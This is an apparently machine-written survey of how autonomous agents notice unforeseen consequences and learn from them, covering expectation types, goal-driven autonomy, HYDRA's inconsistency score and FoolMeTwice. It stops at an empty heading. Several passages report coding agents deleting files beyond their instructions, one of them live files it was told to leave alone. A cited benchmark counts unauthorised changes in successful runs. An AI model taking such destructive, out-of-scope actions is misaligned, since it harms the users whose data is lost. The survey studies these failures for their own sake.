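# How Autonomous Agents Learn from Consequences They Did Not Foresee

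## What an unforeseen consequence is

An unforeseen consequence is a result of an action that an autonomous agent did not predict when it chose the action. An autonomous agent is a system, such as a robot or a computer program, that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each one. To choose sensibly, it needs a way to predict the effects of its actions and of outside events, and whatever it uses for this is its world model. In a classical planning program, the world model is a set of written rules. In an agent built on a large language model, it is mostly implicit in the network's parameters, supplemented by the text in its context window. Deliberation means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several options.

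No amount of care in building an agent's model eliminates unforeseen consequences. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005), a survey of how agents check their plans while carrying them out, traces the difficulty to John McCarthy's 1977 point that nobody can state all the conditions under which an action has its intended effects. This is called the qualification problem. Its counterpart, the ramification problem, is how to represent all of an action's indirect effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) regards such gaps as inevitable whether a person writes the model or a program learns it from data.

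Three more terms describe what happens while a plan is under way. An expectation is a condition the agent predicts will hold at a given point in the plan. A discrepancy is a mismatch between an expectation and what the agent observes. An exogenous event is a change in the world that is not one of the agent's actions, though an action may trigger it. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the game Angry Birds. Launching the bird is the agent's action. The bird's collision with a wooden block is an exogenous event, which happens as soon as its conditions hold, regardless of what the agent prefers.

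### The deleted logs: an invented example

In this invented example, a maintenance agent looks after a company's servers. It receives an alert that a disk is nearly full, with an instruction to free some space. The agent deletes the old log files, confirms that the disk has room, and reports the task complete. An hour later, a billing job fails because it needs those logs to work out what customers owe.

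Learning from this is hard, partly because the failure appears after the agent has closed the task and moved on to other work. Fritz criticised a planning system, proposed by Bjäreland in 1999, that attributed any surprise to outside events if it appeared while the agent was not executing an action. Under that rule, the agent would attribute the billing failure to outside events and never learn that it had caused the failure itself.

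The cause is also hidden. The billing job's error message identifies the missing file but not who removed it. The two events are connected because the job reads this directory, a fact recorded in a configuration file that the agent had no particular reason to open. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a similar hidden link in a real incident. A developer had told a coding agent to rebuild a test copy of some software and leave the live files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files along with the roughly 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. The deletion took less than two minutes and the agent itself reported the damage, so this case is easier to learn from than the billing failure.

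The instruction also did not mention billing, and any check on the stated goal would pass because the disk has free space. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens with 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and found unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The benchmark counted every such change, whether or not the model foresaw it, so it is unclear how many were unforeseen.

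Last, suppose the agent does work out what happened. A lesson is anything it retains from an episode to change later decisions, such as a rule, a stored case or a corrected model, and its scope is the set of situations in which it is meant to apply. The agent could conclude that it should never delete logs, that it should leave this one directory alone, or that before deleting any file it should look for programs that read it. The failure fits all three lessons equally well. Leaving this one directory alone would not protect the next server, and never deleting logs would leave the agent unable to free disk space.

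### Three ways to miss a result

The same billing failure could have come about in three quite different ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The agent may have considered the possibility and accepted the risk. Suppose its model gave a 1 in 100 chance that some program still needed the old logs, and that freeing the space was worth 1 unit while a broken job would lose 40. The expected loss was 0.4, so deleting the logs was the right choice given what the agent believed, even if a job then broke. If the estimate came from about a hundred earlier deletions, one of which broke a job, the new failure raises it to 2 in 101 and the expected loss to about 0.8, which is still less than 1, so the agent should still delete. An agent may have almost nothing to learn from an unlucky result of a sound decision, but if its estimate began as a guess, it should revise that estimate much more on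 the same evidence.

The agent may instead have had the knowledge but not worked out the result. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery was on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulled the wagon out to save the battery. It knew the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not concluded that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. The maintenance agent would have made the same mistake if it had read the billing configuration the week before and never connected it with the deletion.

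Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar case. A coding agent was testing a script meant to block dangerous deletions, and the test correctly flagged the user's home directory as dangerous to delete. But the cleanup step reused the same variable name and so deleted the home directory, which could have been predicted from the agent's own code alone.

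Any agent that has to act in time must stop deducing at some point, so it will fail to foresee some results even if it is told to deduce more. In Dennett's story, the designers build a second robot that works through the implications of its plan, but the bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls.

Working out an implication late is also different from learning a new fact. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) formally separates the two. Learning a fact rules out some of the possibilities a person had in mind, while realising an implication need not rule out any. The paper's example is the experiment in which most subjects judged a woman named Linda more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. A subject who then sees that being both implies being a bank teller has ruled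 out no state of the world, but has corrected their view of which statements are true in which states.

The last way a consequence can be unforeseen is that the agent's model could not represent it. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farming agent that has grown barley for several seasons and chooses among grains and fertilisers. One year the crop comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent's model had no variable for fungus and no action for applying fungicide, so the agent had no probability to correct. More seasons of planting would probably not have given it the idea. The maintenance agent would be in this position if its model described files by size and age but not by which programs read them.

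Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, use a small example to show how failing to foresee an event differs from thinking it impossible. A person can buy an umbrella, save their money, or invest it in Haiti. The investment pays 10 if there is no revolution there and loses 100 if there is one. The umbrella is worth 5 or 6 depending on the weather, and saving is worth 0 or 8. Someone who thinks only about rain, and tacitly takes political calm for granted, chooses the investment because it seems to pay 10 whether or not it rains. Hearing that there might or might not be a revolution can change their choice, even though the statement carries no information about how likely one is. Someone who had already considered a revolution and given it zero probability would have no reason to change their choice.

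Standard planning mathematics does not easily represent unforeseen consequences. In a Markov decision process, the usual model for planning when actions have uncertain effects, the agent starts with a complete list of each action's possible effects and their probabilities. Mohan and colleagues point out that an agent facing real novelty has no such list. When an agent comes to consider a possibility that was missing from its earlier set, the change is called awareness growth, and it needs its own theory of belief.

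With language-model agents, it is hard to distinguish an implication the agent failed to work out from a concept it lacked. A model trained on a large share of the written record has almost certainly encountered the idea that programs read log files. Dekel and colleagues count a possibility as unforeseen even if the person could have conceived of it but did not think of it in time, and most surprises for such agents are probably of this kind. One rough test is to ask the agent, before it acts, whether anything depends on the files. If it then answers correctly, it had the knowledge but needed a prompt to use it, and a lesson as short as that question might be enough. If it looks in the wrong places, it needs new information.

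### Unexpected and unwanted

Whether the agent predicted a result and whether anyone wanted it are separate matters. The deleted logs can supply a case for each combination.

| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | The disk has free space again. | Engineers can no longer look up last year's errors, a price the agent accepted. |
| **Unforeseen** | The nightly backup finishes sooner because it has fewer files to copy. | The billing job fails. |

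The quicker backup is easy to overlook because nobody complains about it. Fritz objected to planning systems that treat every discrepancy as harmful and try to undo it, since some discrepancies open a better route to the goal. A helpful surprise is as good a sign of a gap in the agent's model as a harmful one.

The right-hand column raises a different problem, negative side effects. These are unwanted results, not included in the stated goal, that an agent causes while pursuing it, and the agent may predict them accurately. A self-driving car that minimises travel time could forecast the splash from a puddle and drive through it anyway, because its objective has no penalty for soaking a pedestrian. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may also observe that it has scratched a wall without having any indication that the scratch is bad. So an agent cannot tell which column a surprise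 belongs in just by noticing it.

AI systems that judge other agents' work also have trouble recognising bad side effects. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested ten configurations of such judges on long computer-use tasks. The configuration that did best on side effects correctly labelled 24.1% of them, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. Two configurations labelled no side effects correctly. A judge that chose the wrong label may still have noticed a problem, so these figures measure how well judges identify a side effect as a side effect, which an agent would need to know to learn from it.

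### Unforeseen by whom

Designers also have world models, with different gaps from the agent's. In the barley example, the expert understands the whole problem from the start, and the fungus surprises only the agent. In other cases, no one foresees the consequence. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road and stayed stopped, because the cars were instructed to avoid obstacles and did not know that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. Developers added that knowledge later. An agent may also predict a failure that its designer could not have, for example by reading configuration files on a company's servers that the designer never saw.

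Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that no standard model of knowledge built on a single set of possible states can usefully represent unawareness. Their rough explanation is that such a model uses the same states for the analyst's and the agent's accounts of how the world might be, but an agent who is unaware of something must have a less complete account than the analyst.

Where a correction can come from depends on whether the designer foresaw the consequence that the agent missed. If the designer knew that billing depended on the logs, one line in the agent's instructions would have prevented the failure. If neither knew, an instruction or test written in advance would have covered it only by luck, and the failure itself is the first evidence of the dependency.

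### Why replanning is not enough

Agents have long been able to replan when a plan goes wrong, which means making a new plan from their current state. This often works. If the maintenance agent were told about the billing failure, it could restore the logs from a backup and compress them instead of deleting them, which would leave the billing job working and free some disk space. But replanning does not change the agent's model, so when the same alert arrives on another server next month, deletion still looks like the easiest option and the agent deletes the logs there too.

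Fritz gives a starker example, based on a real robot. A soccer robot has a kicking device, and its model predicts that kicking sends the ball forward. During a match, a fuse blows and disables the kicker. With a chance to score, the robot triggers a kick, sees the ball still in front of it, and correctly detects the discrepancy. It then replans, but kicking still ranks above pushing the ball in its model, so it tries to kick again and repeats this until the chance is gone. Mohan and colleagues describe the problem more generally: an agent that replans assumes that its model is accurate enough and that the failure came from noisy observations or a rare event. The soccer robot observed the ball correctly, but its model was wrong about what the broken kicker would do.

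Language-model agents repeat the pattern on a larger scale. Within one task, an agent can still see the record of its earlier mistakes, which seems to help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already made one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some of that gap may exist only because certain types of error are easier to recover from, regardless of earlier errors. The record is usually lost when the task ends. *SEA-Eval* (2026) calls this episodic amnesia, by analogy with patients who keep their skills but cannot form memories of particular events. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) let an unmodified model try 165 research-assistant tasks three times each. The share solved at least once was 10.9 percentage points higher than with a single attempt, but the model remained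 just as likely to make the same mistakes in a new session.

Learning therefore requires a change to the agent's persistent state, which is the memory, model or parameters that it carries from one task to the next. For the maintenance agent the work falls into six steps, in this order:

1. Notice that something has happened which it did not predict, here that a billing job has failed.
2. Explain the failure by searching back through the trajectory, the record of actions and observations from its attempt at the task, until it reaches the deletion.
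3. Judge whether the result was bad, and for whom, given that the instruction did not mention billing.
4. Store a lesson with a scope attached.
5. Reuse the lesson when a later decision falls within that scope, ideally before choosing the action.
6. Revise the lesson when later results show it to be wrong, too broad or too narrow.

An error at one step passes to the next. If the agent wrongly blames a network fault for the billing failure, it may store and reuse that lesson correctly and still delete the logs again next month.

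Revision belongs on the list because storing a lesson is weak evidence of having learned it. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an agent through 500 tasks as it added to a written playbook after its failures. It failed 142 tasks, and 115 of those failures closely resembled at least one later failure, based on similar wording in the descriptions of the error and its cause. There was no matching run without stored lessons, so the number of repeats the playbook prevented is unknown. To find out whether a revision helps, an agent needs a verifier, a check outside its own judgement that scores whether a task was done correctly. The verifier can also reveal a regression, a loss of performance on tasks the agent could already do. For example, a maintenance agent that has learned to protect logs might let the next disk fill up.

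## How an agent notices a surprise

To notice an unforeseen consequence, an agent has to compare what it observes with what it predicted, so its predictions must be specific enough to turn out wrong. In classical planning, the plan supplies these predictions. The planner describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and its effects, the conditions it adds and removes. To predict the next state, the planner deletes the removed conditions from the current state and inserts the added ones. Repeating this for each action gives a predicted state for every point in the plan, and the agent can use any condition in such a state as an expectation.

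Checking every condition after every action is usually impractical for an agent, because it takes time and power and most conditions have nothing to do with the task. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares six kinds of expectation. Five of them differ in which conditions of the outside world the agent checks.

### What each kind of expectation catches

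This example extends the paper's cases of a beacon that goes out and mud that appears off the agent's route. A robot has to light two beacons, and it can light a beacon only if the beacon has power. It plans to light the first, walk to a halfway point, then walk to the second and light it. The table shows what the robot would check at the halfway point and how it would handle three ways events might have differed from its prediction.

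| Kind of expectation | Checked at the halfway point | First beacon has gone out | Second beacon has lost power | Mud has appeared off the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | Robot is at the halfway point | Missed | Missed until arrival | Ignored |
| **State** | Everything in the predicted state | Caught | Caught | Flagged |
| **Informed** | First beacon is lit, robot is at the halfway point | Caught | Missed until arrival | Ignored |
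| **Goal regression** | First beacon is lit, robot is at the halfway point, second beacon has power | Caught | Caught | Ignored |
| **Goldilocks** | Same as goal regression here | Caught | Caught | Ignored |

Immediate expectations cover the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one. The robot will discover that the second beacon has no power when it arrives and checks, but it has no reason to recheck the first. It can finish the plan while the first beacon is off and conclude that it has succeeded.

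State expectations cover the whole predicted state, so they catch the most surprises. But they also make the robot stop and reconsider because of mud that is not on its route.

Informed expectations add up the effects of all the actions so far and drop any that a later action undid. They leave out conditions that the plan needs but no action produced, such as the second beacon's power. But the agent can use them without a complete plan, for example when it chooses one action at a time.

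In goal regression, the agent works backwards from the goal. For each action, starting with the last, it removes the conditions that the action will bring about and adds the ones the action needs. Here the goal is that both beacons are lit. For the final action, the agent removes "second beacon is lit" and adds "robot is at the second beacon" and "second beacon has power". For the walk, it replaces "robot is at the second beacon" with "robot is at the halfway point". The remaining conditions are the smallest set that the rest of the plan depends on. If the robot has to replan, though, it may have been checking the wrong conditions.

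Goldilocks expectations are for an agent that has a plan but no explicit goal. The agent computes them with the same backward procedure, but starts from all the effects the plan will have accumulated by its end. After lighting the second beacon, the robot would therefore also expect to be standing next to it, even if its position doesn't matter.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that every kind of expectation in the table except immediate expectations guarantees that the goal holds when the agent stops. Informed expectations don't always guarantee this, because the robot would never have checked the first beacon if it had been lit from the start. The paper also ranks goal regression as needing the fewest checks and state expectations the most. In the beacon example, goal regression needs one more check than informed expectations, but over a long plan it saves work by dropping each effect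 once nothing later depends on it.

The sixth kind, metacognitive expectations, applies to the agent's own reasoning. For example, an agent may expect to be able to explain any discrepancy it finds. Suppose a mechanical fault makes a self-driving car stop much sooner than its model predicts. The car detects the early stop but can't explain it, so it examines its model of braking. In the 2019 account, a human expert still had to write these expectations.

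How much the choice matters depends on how much effort checking takes. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, tested this in two simulated worlds. In one, Marsworld, an agent lights beacons, fires and flares that can go out after it leaves. The agent can look at nearby objects without penalty, but checking a distant one carries a penalty of 1 unit. Over 1,000 random scenarios, agents with immediate expectations missed most of their goals. Agents with informed expectations achieved all of them, with a much lower total penalty than agents that checked everything they had seen.

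The researchers then let agents confirm that they had reached the goal before stopping, and varied how often they checked their informed expectations. In Marsworld, checking after every action used 9.6% of the maximum possible sensing, checking after every five actions used 3.2%, and checking after every twenty used 7.3%. Checking every twenty actions used more sensing than checking every five because the agent repeatedly concluded that it had finished, found that it had not, and resumed work. Five was also the best interval in the other world, where the agent built towers of blocks. It probably won't be the best in other settings, since the best interval depends on how quickly the world changes.

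### The goal-driven autonomy cycle

Once an agent has found a discrepancy, it has to decide what to do about it. Goal-driven autonomy is a model of agents that can respond by changing their goals, and it has four steps:

1. **Discrepancy detection:** the agent compares its expectations with what it observes.
2. **Explanation:** it forms a hypothesis about what caused the discrepancy.
3. **Goal formulation:** it proposes new goals in light of the discrepancy and the explanation.
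4. **Goal selection:** it chooses which of its old and new goals to pursue next.

Dannenhauer's *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* describes a naval convoy that is delivering equipment when an escort ship detects an unknown contact. An agent that can only replan would look for another way to make the delivery. A goal-driven agent could instead abandon the delivery and return to port, or hold the convoy and send escorts to identify the contact.

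The last three steps run only if the first one finds a discrepancy, so the agent doesn't try to explain any it misses. Like replanning, the cycle can also leave the agent's world model unchanged, so the next unknown contact could surprise it just as much.

### HYDRA's inconsistency score

Expecting an exact value works badly for measured quantities, because a robot that expects to be at 4 metres will often be at 3.98. Some agents predict a range instead. If a vehicle has between 40 and 42 litres of fuel and a trip should use 5, the agent expects between 35 and 37 litres to remain and treats only a reading outside that range as a discrepancy.

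HYDRA, the agent architecture built by Mohan and colleagues, measures how far a whole trajectory departed from the prediction. It simulates its plan using its own model, compares each predicted state with the state it actually observed, and combines the differences into an inconsistency score:

C = (1/|τ|) Σ γ^i ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖

Here τ is the trajectory and |τ| is the number of states in it. The double bars stand for the distance between two states, and i is the index of a state, starting from 0. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later states less weight.

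Suppose a trajectory has three states with distances of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The first state contributes 0, the second contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the third contributes 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. The total is 0.585, and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.195.

The score discounts later differences because small sensing and rounding errors build up, so predicted and observed states drift apart even when the model is right. But the discount also makes the score less sensitive to real effects that come late. With γ at 0.9, a difference at i = 50 has about 1/157 the weight of the same difference at i = 2.

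HYDRA treats a score as significant only above a threshold, which its designers set by hand for each of three test environments:

- **CartPole++**, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, has a threshold of 0.009. The model of the cart and pole is accurate, so even a small departure means something.
- **ScienceBirds**, a version of Angry Birds, has a threshold of 10 and its own scoring formula. Each pig that is alive in the prediction but dead in reality, or the reverse, adds 50, and the formula also adds the difference between the predicted and actual maximum height of the bird.
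- **PogoStick**, a Minecraft task of crafting a pogo stick, has a threshold of 2. The score is mainly the difference between the predicted and actual numbers of objects.

These thresholds are on different scales, so 10 isn't necessarily more lenient than 0.009. In ScienceBirds, one wrong prediction about a pig exceeds the threshold, but an error in the bird's height has to be large to do so.

HYDRA has two other monitors, although it doesn't use them in every environment. One detects objects of an unknown type. In ScienceBirds, the agent shoots a bird at an unknown object, which is an easy way to find out what the object does. The other monitor compares the reward for an action with the reward that a neural network predicts from experience in the unchanged game.

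The monitors are sensitive to different changes. Mohan and colleagues tested the reward monitor on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.909 when gravity stopped affecting the birds but only 0.528 when a storm pushed them about. It scored 0.536 on a new orange bird, which the object monitor also missed because it classified the bird as a red one. The agent could still play the game, so missing the orange bird did little harm.

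### False alarms and misses

An agent with a lower threshold catches more real changes but also flags more noise. HYDRA's designers chose its threshold by looking at the scores the agent produced when nothing had changed. Some missed changes are harmless. When gravity in CartPole++ roughly doubled, HYDRA did not try to repair its model, and its performance barely fell.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for the surprise to happen again. In ScienceBirds, HYDRA acts on the inconsistency score or the reward monitor only if one of them exceeds its threshold for more than three consecutive episodes. Suppose noise pushes the score over the threshold in 1 of every 10 ordinary episodes, independently each time. The chance that any given four consecutive episodes all exceed it is then 1 in 10,000. But if a real change pushes the score over in 8 of 10 episodes, there is only a 41% chance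 that the first four episodes after the change all exceed the threshold. The agent would usually take longer to respond, and would keep acting on a wrong model until it did. Waiting also doesn't filter out errors that recur because the model was always slightly wrong.

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent that needs less repetition to notice a change. WorldCloner learns explicit rules about what its actions do, such as which key opens a door, and combines them with a neural network that chooses actions. It concludes that the world has changed if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if the same state leads to a wrong prediction on more than two consecutive visits. Its test environments are simple grids where actions have fixed results, so two failures are strong evidence of a change.

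Waiting for a surprise to repeat makes sense in a game that resets after every episode, but much less sense when each repetition does damage. For example, a maintenance agent that needed four harmful deletions before it treated its model as possibly wrong would break billing on four servers.

I expect a better threshold to depend on how harmful a miss would be as well as on how noisy the observations are. If ignoring a real problem is 40 times as bad as investigating, the agent should investigate whenever it thinks the chance of a real problem is above 1 in 40. HYDRA's thresholds reflect how accurate its model is, but not how harmful a missed change could be.

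An agent can't detect a change it never encounters, whatever threshold it uses. In one test by Balloch and colleagues, a maze contained lava that destroyed the agent. The researchers then made the lava harmless, which opened a shorter route to the goal. The old route still worked as predicted, so an agent that had settled on it had little reason to touch the lava. WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react. DreamerV2, an agent with a neural world model, had still not found the shortcut after 2.5 million steps.

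### Surprises that are not problems

Noise causes false alarms, but an agent can also detect something real that doesn't matter to it. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, by Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, gives the example of a roommate who unexpectedly plays loud music, which is a problem for someone studying for an exam but not for someone doing laundry.

Under one formal test, a discrepancy is a problem if the agent has a goal that no plan can achieve without first removing the discrepancy, and an explanation that traces the discrepancy to a cause the agent did not intend. Any other discrepancy is a benign anomaly, and the agent carries on with its plan.

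In one experiment, a simulated underwater vehicle cleared mines from a harbour. The vehicle expected mines in two marked areas inside a shipping lane, so a mine anywhere else was a surprise. Only a mine in the lane could sink a ship. One agent cleared every unexpected mine it met, another cleared only those in the lane, and a third ignored them all. When there were many mines and little time before six ships set out, about two more ships got through safely with the selective agent than with the first.

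In a second simulation, the agent ran an institution whose employees sometimes objected to its policies. An agent that settled every dispute did slightly better for a while, but it ran out of money after 140 policies and its reputation began to fall. The selective agent settled only the disputes that could lead to a strike, and its money lasted longer.

These results show that being selective helps when resources are limited, but the designers supplied much of the judgement. The vehicle's listed goals were to clear the two marked areas and return home, and a mine elsewhere in the lane did not obviously block any of them. The mine counted as a problem because the designers had written an explanation pattern for mines in the lane. Without that pattern, the vehicle might have passed the mine and completed its task.

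An anomaly that an agent can safely ignore now may still be worth recording. For example, a mine outside the vehicle's lane needs no immediate response, but it shows that the vehicle's map of the mines is incomplete. An agent that discards every harmless anomaly loses evidence that could improve its model before the next mission.

### Testing these methods on the deleted logs

None of these methods, as described, would catch the billing failure from the earlier example. When the maintenance agent closes the task, its immediate expectations hold because the files are gone and the space is free. Its informed expectations cover the same effects, so they hold too. Goal regression leaves only the goal to check at the end, and the goal has been met. Even state expectations hold, because the billing job hasn't run yet and nothing in the predicted state is wrong. The metacognitive expectation doesn't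 apply because there is no discrepancy to explain.

The goal does hold when the agent stops, as guaranteed, but that doesn't help the agent notice the harm. Goal regression and informed expectations save effort by checking only what the task involves, and this harm occurs outside it. The maintenance agent doesn't check the billing job, just as the robot doesn't check for mud off its route.

HYDRA's monitors also miss the failure. The server contains no unknown object, and the agent gets full reward for freeing the space. The trajectory ends before the failure, so the inconsistency score does not include it. Extending the trajectory by an hour would not be enough, because the score discounts later differences and the agent would still need to be observing the billing job.

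A narrow check can pass even when an action has done serious damage. In the home-directory case reported by Tom's Hardware, the mistaken deletion freed 700 GB, so a test for free space would have passed. In the incident with the linked folders, TechRadar reports that the version-control system could still list thousands of filenames afterwards but could no longer recover their contents, so a check that the files were still listed would have missed the loss.

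The maintenance agent could do better by continuing to check some of its expectations after the task ends. Before deleting anything, it could record which scheduled jobs succeeded on their last run, then check each job again after its next scheduled time. It would only need to expect that jobs that worked before should still work, even if it didn't know that billing reads the logs. This would catch the billing failure an hour later. It would not help an agent that had correctly predicted the failure and deleted the logs anyway, because the outcome would match its prediction.

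Watching more jobs also brings more false alarms. If a server runs 200 jobs a day and each has a 1% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the agent will see about two such failures a day. Filtering failures with the test from Kondrakunta and colleagues could discard the important one, because a broken billing job doesn't stop the agent from freeing disk space. The test would flag the billing failure only if keeping the company's services running were also one of the agent's goals.

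The agent also has to decide how long to keep watching. The billing job fails within an hour, but a yearly tax report that reads the same logs might not fail for months. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, the agent must find the problem within that time to restore the logs. The agent can still learn from failures that appear later, but to prevent the loss it has to check before deleting the logs, such as by looking up which programs have opened them in the past year.

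## Finding the cause and correcting the model

After an agent notices a surprise, it has to find the cause before it can correct its model. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) described HACKER, an early program that solved problems with toy blocks and learned from bugs in its own plans. HACKER kept a library of procedures, indexed by the kind of problem each one solved. When none of them applied, it wrote a new one and debugged it. A typical bug appears when a program has to put block A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again to move B. Swapping the two steps fixes the procedure.

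In a case like this, the program already has the facts it needs to foresee the problem. Later researchers built agents that can also cope when the model is incomplete or incorrect.

### How FoolMeTwice infers a missing event

*Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) describes an agent, FoolMeTwice, that learns about exogenous events missing from its model. One of its test worlds, MudWorld, is a grid with mud on some squares. Mud halves the robot's speed, but the robot can't see it. The robot doesn't expect the drop in speed the first time it enters mud, because nothing in its initial model would slow it down.

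The agent first tries to explain the surprise with events it already knows. It keeps a history of its actions, its observations and the events it believes took place, and it looks for contradictions. For example, the history may show the robot at full speed after one step and at half speed after the next, with nothing to slow it. To remove a contradiction, the agent can add a known event, remove one it had assumed, or suppose that something it couldn't see was different at the start. Each change may create new contradictions, so the agent keeps searching until the history is consistent or it reaches a limit of 50 changes.

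If the agent finds no consistent history, it concludes that an event missing from its model took place. To estimate when, it allows itself to cover a contradiction with a patch, a placeholder event that changes one fact at the point where the history breaks down. It then chooses the history with the lowest total cost:

| Change to the history | Cost |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing a known event, or supposing a different starting condition | 1 |
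| Dropping an event that the agent learned earlier | 5 |
| Adding a patch | 10 |

A history with one patch and two ordinary changes has a total penalty of 12, so the agent prefers it to a history with two patches, which has a penalty of 20. It would also choose nine ordinary changes over a single patch, because Molineaux and Aha treat a known event as more plausible than an unknown one. The penalty of 5 for dropping a learned event is a compromise. If it were higher than the penalty for a patch, the agent might keep a false event and invent a second one to cancel it. If it were only 1, the agent would discard learned events too easily.

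A patch shows what changed and roughly when, but not what triggered the event behind the change. To find the trigger, the agent collects the states it believes held during each stretch of history that contains a patch, since any of them could have set off the event. It then looks for a set of conditions that holds at least once in every such stretch and never outside those stretches. It starts with the condition that the effect has not happened yet and adds others one at a time.

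Molineaux and Aha illustrate this with *The Princess Bride*, in which Buttercup sinks into sand. At first Buttercup is in a house and Westley is in a stable. Later Buttercup is under a tree, where the ground is sandy, and Westley is on a path. From examples like these, the agent could learn the following event:

- **Conditions:** Buttercup is not already sinking, and is somewhere sandy.
- **Effect:** Buttercup sinks rapidly.

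"Westley is on the path" would distinguish those two states equally well, so the agent needs more examples to rule it out. The learned event is also narrower than the one a person would infer. The agent learns each effect for a particular individual, so the event covers Buttercup in any sandy place but not Westley.

Once the event is in the model, the planner can avoid triggering it. The agent reviews its learned events after every scenario. If it again fails to predict the same effect, or a learned event predicts an effect that doesn't happen, it discards the causes it had learned for that effect and relearns them from all its examples.

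### What the FoolMeTwice test found

Molineaux and Aha tested the agent in two simulated worlds, MudWorld and Satellites, each with one event missing from the agent's model. In Satellites, three satellites share 12 instruments and must take five images. Photographing an object that is too bright breaks the lens. Repairing it takes 10 units of time, while turning a satellite takes 1.

The researchers ran ten replications in each world, each time measuring how long the agent took to complete 25 test scenarios before and after it trained on five others. Within those five training scenarios, FoolMeTwice gained more than 90% relative to optimal performance, which the researchers measured using an agent with a complete model. After even one training scenario, the agent performed significantly better than it had with its initial model.

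Both worlds suited FoolMeTwice because the missing event always happened when its conditions held, and the agent could observe a sign of each hidden cause. The robot received a signal on squares next to mud, and the satellites saw a flare when they calibrated on a bright object. FoolMeTwice can't learn events that happen only some of the time when their conditions hold, or conditions that depend on numbers, such as a server slowing down when its disk is more than 90% full. The researchers compared it only with versions of itself, so the test does not show whether another learning method would have done as well.

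A more general weakness is that FoolMeTwice treats a failed search as proof of a gap in its model. The search can also fail because there are too many possibilities to check. With two possible changes at each step, a search 50 steps deep could have about a million billion branches. The agent may therefore invent an event to explain something its model already covered. It can also make the opposite mistake. When its observations are ambiguous, it may find a history that fits them but is false, and then it has no reason to learn anything.

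### HYDRA's search over small edits

HYDRA responds to a high inconsistency score by correcting the numbers in its model. Its designers list the numbers it may change and choose a fixed step for each. An edit moves one number up or down by one step, and a repair is a sequence of edits. Mohan and colleagues describe the search as follows:

1. Begin with an empty repair, which leaves the model as it is.
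2. Take the most promising repair so far and create new candidates by adding one edit to it.
3. For each candidate, simulate the agent's plan in the edited model and score the result against what actually happened.
4. Stop if a score is below the threshold. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

A repair is more promising if it has a low score and few edits, so HYDRA tends to find small changes.

In one CartPole++ test, the researchers made the cart ten times heavier. HYDRA's model started with a cart mass of 1, which the search changed in steps of 1. Nine increases brought the mass to 10, the correct value. The edited model's inconsistency score was 0.0067561, below the threshold of 0.009, so the search stopped. The repair adds 9 to the cart's mass and leaves gravity, the pole and the force of each push unchanged. A designer can read this repair and check whether it makes sense.

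The list for CartPole++ contains 14 numbers, which gives 28 possible edits. Up to nine edits in any mixture could produce about 50 million repairs. HYDRA's ranking lets it skip most of these, and the general search took 19 seconds to handle the heavier cart. A restricted search allows only one kind of edit in each repair, which leaves 252 candidates of up to nine edits. The restricted search took 1.34 seconds on average, but it can find the right answer only if a single number accounts for the whole surprise.

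These are the main results for the three environments:

| Environment | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **CartPole++** | The cart became ten times heavier | Performance fell to about 40% and returned to about 100% in as few as 6 episodes |
| **CartPole++** | Each push became twice as strong | HYDRA estimated the new force at 20 or 21 newtons; the true value was 20 |
| **ScienceBirds** | Gravity increased, so birds fell short | Performance recovered by episode 28, after a change at episode 7 |
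| **PogoStick** | Trees produced two, three or five times as many logs | HYDRA corrected its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000 |

The PogoStick surprise was helpful. The agent could have kept using its old plan, but the corrected model let it find a shorter one.

With the heavier cart, a neural network that kept learning by trial and error reached only about 40% of the best performance after 300 episodes. HYDRA had a large advantage in this comparison because its designers had already put the cart's mass on the list. The network had to adjust its behaviour with no built-in concept of mass.

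HYDRA's first repair was sometimes wrong. When each push became four times as strong, one episode did not always contain enough evidence to identify the change, and HYDRA corrected the repair after it had more evidence. In another test, the researchers raised gravity to about eight times its normal value. HYDRA kept trying to repair its model, although even a perfect model would not have let it control the cart well enough to balance the pole.

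### Changes that no edit can express

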